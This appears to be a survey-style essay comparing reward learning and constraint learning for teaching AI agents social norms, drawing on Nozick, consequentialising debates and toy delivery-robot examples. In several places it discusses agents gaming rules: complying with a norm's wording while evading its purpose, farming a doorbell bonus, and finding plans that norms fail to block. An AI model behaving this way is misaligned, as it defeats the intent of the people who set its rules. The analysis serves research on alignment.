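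### Rules from the logs of language-model agents

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, leave detailed logs that could serve as demonstrations. Recent work extracts rules from such logs, but these rules are mostly about completing tasks.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds a small automaton from records of what agents did, using only positive examples. The automaton represents which step tends to follow which, and can predict the next step or warn that a run is likely to fail. If every recorded agent asked the user before deleting a file, the automaton would contain that sequence. It would also contain any harmless routine that every agent happened to follow, and positive examples alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

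*RIMRULE* (2026) learns from failures instead. It runs an agent on training tasks, keeps the runs that ended in a wrong answer or a tool error, and drafts a rule from each. It then merges the drafts into a compact set, favouring short, useful rules. This will catch a badly formatted request, but it won't catch an agent that reads someone's private messages and then gives the right answer, because that run doesn't count as a failure.

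In *LogicGuard* (2025), a language model reads an agent's complete trajectories and proposes rules in temporal logic to stop inefficient behaviour. If the agent keeps trying to break a rule, the system removes it so the agent can explore other strategies. This makes sense for efficiency rules, but with privacy rules it would remove the protections that the agent most often tries to break.

These methods could also represent norms of conduct, since an automaton or a temporal formula can encode a rule such as "ask before deleting". Getting suitable data is harder, because logs of successful runs record what agents usually do, which may include habits that the people they work for would object to.

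### Asking people for their norms

Norms can also be given as explicit rules instead of being learned from demonstrations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a system that uses such rules, with advisers representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. At each step, the advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the circumstances, and the agent learns to do its task while respecting their verdicts.

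Glazier and colleagues prefer demonstrations because writing norms by hand takes expert knowledge of both the rules and the setting. Alcaraz acknowledges this difficulty, especially for exceptions and exceptions to exceptions, and proposes an algorithm to extract the reasons behind them automatically. The two approaches could complement each other. Residents can easily say "don't drive through gardens without asking", while recordings may be better at showing how close to a flower bed is too close.

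Explicit rules have their own weakness, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent may learn to comply with the wording of a norm while avoiding the restriction it was meant to impose. Suppose a delivery robot may cross gardens only when it is carrying urgent medicine. It could wait at the depot until an ordinary delivery becomes urgent, then take the shorter route through the gardens. A learner that inferred the same exception from demonstrations could exploit it in the same way.

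### The test nobody in this group has run

A convincing test would use human demonstrators, a norm the researchers hadn't built in, and a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. The table compares the main studies on these points.

| Study | Demonstrators | Source of the norm | New situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues | A program with a penalty for eating ghosts | The researchers | No, the same maze |
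| Glazier and colleagues, 2021 and 2022 | Programs that knew the constraints | The researchers | New grids, with new demonstrations |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Programs that knew the norms | The researchers | No, the same orchard |
| Yang and colleagues | 96 people | The players' behaviour, as the researchers interpreted it | New encounters in the same game |

None of these studies meets all three conditions. The first three show that a learner can recover a norm from well-behaved programs when its features or candidate rules already include the right concept. Yang and colleagues show that people's behaviour contains regularities worth learning, but relied on human analysts to find them.

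One reason for the gap is that nobody has a list of real norms to check a robot against. Scoring the robot is easy when a researcher writes the rule, but if the rule comes from couriers in a real town, the researcher has to find out separately what it is. One way would be to record couriers in several towns, train the robot on all but one, and ask residents of the remaining town which of its planned routes they would object to. The test would have to include trips where breaking a local custom would save a lot of time, because a robot that follows the custom only when it has nothing to gain by breaking it may not have learned it.

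## Do constraint learners capture process values that reward learners miss?

Suppose two robots deliver identical parcels at the same time, one by the pavement and the other across a garden. If the reward depends only on when parcels arrive, both trips earn the same reward, so no learner that fits such a reward can represent what was wrong with crossing the garden. The problem is that the reward leaves out the route, and a constraint that depended only on arrival times would have the same problem.

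Most reward functions in this field depend on more than the outcome. The usual form, r(s, a), depends on every state and action along the way, and if the state includes memory, it can also depend on whether the garden's owner agreed to the crossing. A fair comparison gives the reward learner and the constraint learner the same information, so both can draw the same distinctions. But a reward function gives crossing the garden a penalty that other rewards can outweigh, while a constraint limits crossing. Does a limit capture something about how people value process that a penalty doesn't?

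### Limits that are not goals

Philosophers argued about this well before engineers did. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described two ways to take rights seriously. The first is to make minimizing violations a goal. Nozick objected that this could justify punishing an innocent person to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several others. He proposed treating rights instead as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Someone who accepts a side constraint against punishing the innocent won't do it even to reduce the number of such punishments.

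This is based on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, so nobody may sacrifice one person to benefit others without that person's consent.

The constrained MDP has a similar structure, with a goal in the reward and a separate limit. But a constraint learner does not necessarily recover side constraints, because a budget adds up violations over time, which brings it closer to the view that Nozick rejected.

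### Why learn norms instead of preferences?

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, raised a related objection to IRL, which Stuart Russell and others had proposed as a way to make AI systems behave as people want. They argued that people judge an action by its intention, the reasons for it, the norms that apply and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A robot that has watched people queue could report that this is what standing in line looks like. A person might want to hear that the robot is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work, but a reward inferred from behaviour contains neither explanation.

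Arnold and colleagues also show that a reward on the current state alone can't express some norms that depend on earlier events, and a cost function has the same limit. They accept that extra memory would help, but point out that IRL alone provides no way to determine what to remember.

They propose writing norms in logic and letting the agent maximise reward only among the options that best satisfy those norms. An agent could learn such norms from plain-language instructions as well as from behaviour, and people could inspect and correct the norms.

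*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. A preference only orders two options, and people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about these things. The paper proposes instead aligning each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated.

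They argue partly that some options are hard to compare, such as a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. A reward function always ranks or ties two options, whereas a norm can leave them unranked. This gives ICRL only a limited advantage, because an ICRL learner combines its constraint with a nominal reward, which still ranks every permitted option.

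Their other arguments are more practical. An agent that follows norms has to learn a limited set of constraints instead of a large number of preferences. And people who would never agree on one scale for all consequences may still agree on a few rules, such as keeping out of each other's gardens.

Some alignment researchers go further and suspect that norms are easier to learn than values. People struggle to say what they value, yet they pick up their society's norms. A system that has reliably learned what not to do may also be enough to avoid catastrophe while people stay in charge. However, if the norms block one plan, a capable system with a goal may find the closest plan they fail to block.

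Demski, in *Learning Normativity*, adds that norms come out of complex negotiation, so they needn't maximise any set of values. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI systems should fit in with a society's shared judgments about acceptable behaviour, and adapt as those judgments change. Current methods do this badly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that learning from annotators' preferences fixes the target at the moment of data collection. Learning from demonstrations has the same problem. If the town lifts its ban on crossing gardens, a robot trained on last year's deliveries will go on obeying it.

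Nearly all of this supports norms as a target, but it gives much less support to inferring them from demonstrations or storing them as a cost function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention constrained maximisation as only one way people might weigh their values against each other, and they doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about the concepts behind those decisions.

### Writing a duty as a ranking

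A defender of rewards can borrow an argument from moral philosophy. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To "consequentialise" another kind of moral theory is to find a ranking that places the outcomes of that theory's right acts highest. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore are prominent defenders of this idea. For example, Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, turns an absolute rule against lying into a ranking where each person assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies. According to what Dreier calls the Extensional Equivalence Thesis, every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act.

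Reinforcement learning has its own versions of both tricks, which are to make a penalty infinite and to add to the state whatever the norm depends on. Nozick had already noted that one could include a side constraint in a goal by giving infinite negative weight to "my" violations, and he dismissed this as gimmicky.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, objects that if every theory could be rewritten in consequentialist form, consequentialism would have no content. He defines consequentialism precisely and shows that several sorts of theory don't fit the definition. One sort has rankings that differ from person to person. Under a rule against lying, for example, I rank a world with my lie below a world with yours, and you do the reverse. Another sort allows dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. This doesn't fit because a ranking of finitely many options always has at least one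 at the top, which consequentialism counts as right.

A third sort, roughly, leads to choices that no single ranking fits. For example, a polite guest who never picks the largest slice of cake takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also offered.

Philosophers still dispute these limits. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues against Brown that even a theory with one ranking for everyone can include constraints on what each person does. By contrast, *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) concludes that neither Kantian ethics nor Aristotle's virtue ethics can be recast as consequentialist.

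Brown's limits matter less for a robot than for moral theory. Two robots don't need to share a ranking, so each can have a reward that penalises only its own trespasses. A designer can handle the cake example by recording which options were available. Dilemmas are the exception, but many designers would welcome a reward that picks the least bad option in a dilemma, because a hard constraint leaves the robot with no permitted policy.

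A different reply seems to me harder for defenders of rewards to answer, so it deserves more space than the technical literature usually gives it.

Two theories can agree about every act and still disagree about the reasons. Someone with a duty not to lie refrains because of what a lie does to the person who hears it, while the matching consequentialist ranking only lists the lie as very bad. Consequentialisers have replies to this objection. For example, *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, on Daily Nous, defines deontology as the view that restrictions on our acts rest on a duty to respect persons, and argues that a consequentialist can accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three types of consequentialising and notes that many objections apply only to some of them. Schroeder thinks the failure of the consequentialisers' arguments has implications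 for economics and decision theory, which sometimes represent other ethical theories in a consequentialist form, and the same worry applies to reward functions.

Reasons also matter to an engineer with no interest in moral theory. Dreier's thesis is that a ranking exists that matches on every possible act. But a learner has to choose a ranking or constraint based on a few hundred trips, and many candidates that agree on those trips disagree elsewhere. People use the reason for a norm to extend it to new cases. A learner without the reason has to extend the norm some other way, and can reach different results in at least four kinds of situation.

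### When the stakes rise

In grid experiments, Yue and colleagues showed that a learned ban can hold when the goal becomes more valuable. But it holds because a hard constraint applies regardless of reward, not because there is evidence that the expert would respect the ban however valuable the goal became.

Refusing to break a constraint isn't always right, either. Nozick himself left open whether people may violate side constraints to avert a catastrophe, and everyday norms give way for much less, though only for some kinds of gain. Suppose a designer values a life at 1,000 points and a parcel at 1, and the robot has learned a penalty of 500 for crossing a garden. A robot with a flat ban would never cross, but this one will cross to bring a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped, as most people would want. It will also cross to deliver 600 parcels on time.

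Either learner can get both cases right if its features include medical emergencies. Without such a feature, the constraint learner's ban leaves the patient to die, and the reward learner's penalty allows trespassing for profit. Trespassing is clearly the smaller mistake when the norm is about gardens, but a ban is the safer default for a norm against killing, because a mistaken estimate of what is at stake can't override it.

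### One violation now or five later

Suppose a delivery robot's brakes are failing at the top of a hill. If it stays on the road, it will slide through five gardens, but if it steers through one garden now, it will reach a level lane and stop. Both routes earn the same task reward, and each garden entered has a cost of 1.

| What the robot follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| A penalty for each garden entered | Steers through one garden |
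| A strict priority on fewest violations | Steers through one garden |
| A budget of 1 | Steers through one garden, since five would exceed the budget |
| A budget of 0 | Has no permitted course |
| A ban on steering into gardens | Carries on and slides through five |

Only the ban on steering works like a side constraint, which forbids breaking a norm even to prevent other violations of it. The budget of 1 requires that trade, so a constrained MDP can favor it just as a reward function can.

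Discounting complicates this further. With a discount factor of 0.99, five violations more than 160 steps away carry a smaller total penalty than one violation now. The robot would then prefer the later five because they are delayed, which has nothing to do with respect for the norm.

Most householders would probably want the robot to steer, so the side constraint looks like the wrong model here. Judgments change when the norm is more serious. A doctor who has poisoned five patients may not kill a sixth and use the organs to save them, even though the doctor would then have killed one person instead of five.

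A reward can imitate the side constraint on the hill by penalising the steering and not the sliding. If the later violations would be deliberate too, it also needs something like a steep discount on penalties. With at most one violation per step and a discount factor below 1/2, an immediate violation outweighs all later ones together. However, a violation ten steps away then carries less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one, so the robot has little reason to avoid situations that will force one. A ban on single acts has the same problem unless the robot plans ahead. Consequentialisers solve this more neatly by letting the ranking change with time as well as from person to person, but a reward learner normally fits one ranking of whole trips.

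Nozick's example involves violations by other people, and both constraint learners and reward learners usually handle that case. Their costs and penalties apply to the robot's own actions, so it gains nothing by driving over one flower bed to stop five other robots from doing the same. If the designer instead rewards the number of intact flower beds in town, the robot gets more reward by driving over one bed to save five.

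Learning whether an expert will commit one violation to prevent five would require demonstrations in which the expert faces that choice. The common benchmark of simulated robots and highway driving has none. Methods that accept only violation-free demonstrations would also have to discard every trip on which the expert chose to commit the one violation.

### A norm, a fear or a habit

Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shop where an agent can buy or steal a trinket. The trinket costs 30 points and is worth 60 to the agent, and an agent caught stealing loses 100 points. They use the shop to show that IRL trained on demonstrations by thieves will learn to steal, but demonstrations by honest agents can also mislead a learner.

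Buying earns 30 points. Stealing earns 60, minus a 100-point fine if the expert is caught, ignoring a small time penalty. A purely selfish expert buys whenever the chance of getting caught is above 30%. Suppose the chance is 50% and the expert always buys. If the nominal reward leaves out the fine, stealing is worth 60, so an ICRL learner infers a ban. If the nominal reward includes the fine, stealing is worth only 10 on average, so the learner has no reason to infer a ban. In both cases, the learner's conclusion is the same whatever the expert's reason for buying.

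Other situations do separate the motives:

| Situation | Follows a norm against theft | Fears the fine | Pays out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | Buys | Steals | Buys |
| The owner is giving trinkets away | Takes one free | Takes one free | Tries to pay |

A reward learner and a constraint learner could each tell the three experts apart if they had records from both situations and features for the camera and the owner's offer, but neither can do so with records from only an ordinary day.

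The reason for a norm also determines its exceptions. A delivery robot may cross a bare lawn in January if people keep out of gardens to protect the flowers, but not if they do so to protect the residents' privacy. Deliveries recorded only in summer fit both reasons, so they can't be used to tell which one applies. This matters because responsible agents must respect norms but also depart from them when blind compliance would lead to worse outcomes, as Singh and Singh argue in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*.

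An agent that stores explicit norms can point to the one it is following, an advantage that *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* emphasises. But an owner who hears "no driving through gardens" still doesn't learn what the rule is for. ICML's *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk by Hadfield, proposes training models to give justifications that stand up in debate. That could reveal reasons, though a persuasive justification may not be what produced the behaviour.

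This is the strongest case for a reward learner. If it can assign separate penalties to crushed flowers and intrusion, it has represented what the norm protects, and the January exception follows without being listed. A cost function over the same features could also do this, but a learner that bans places can't. The counterargument is that many norms work because people don't reconsider the reasons each time. Drivers wait at a red light even when the road is empty, and a robot that waits only when it expects cross traffic will eventually misjudge the traffic.

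### Consulting people

Constraints work well for norms about what to avoid. Some process values, however, require an agent to do something, and AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) notes that social, legal and ethical norms often go beyond simple safety constraints.

Suppose an expert rings five neighbours' doorbells before changing a delivery route. The town requires only one visit, and each visit reduces the reward by 0.2 points. Under the usual ICRL definition, an action that would have earned more reward and that the expert never takes must carry a constraint cost. Skipping a visit would have earned 0.2 more, so the learner infers that all five visits are compulsory, even though the expert made four of them out of generosity.

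A reward learner can infer a bonus of at least 0.2 per visit, which is closer to the truth. Such a bonus can also represent more consultation as better. A constraint can only set a minimum, because costs are never negative. Arnold and colleagues make a similar point about kindness towards children, which ranges from helping a child who has fallen in the street to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families.

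If the learned bonus is 0.3 per visit, the robot gains a net 0.1 each time it rings, so it can keep raising its reward by ringing the same bell. Giving the bonus only once per household prevents this, but the robot can still ring, ignore the answer and drive on. It can do the same under a constraint that requires a visit.

Consulting is difficult to learn because it isn't an observable movement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point about helpfulness, which one can judge only by estimating what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the act furthered it. Judging whether someone has consulted a neighbour requires knowing whether the neighbour understood the question and whether the answer could have changed the plan. Demonstrations can provide some evidence of this. If the expert drops the new route whenever two neighbours object, a learner with memory can infer that objections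 count. If the expert never changes the plan, the visits may be a formality.

Yet people can also resent not being asked about a plan they would have approved. The route is the same either way, so the value lies in being asked. Both learners can represent this, the constraint learner as a ban on proceeding without asking and the reward learner as a bonus for asking. They may still miss the respect for the residents that makes the expert ask. If a neighbour is holding a funeral, for example, a robot that has learned only to ring first will ring the bell, although the expert would not.
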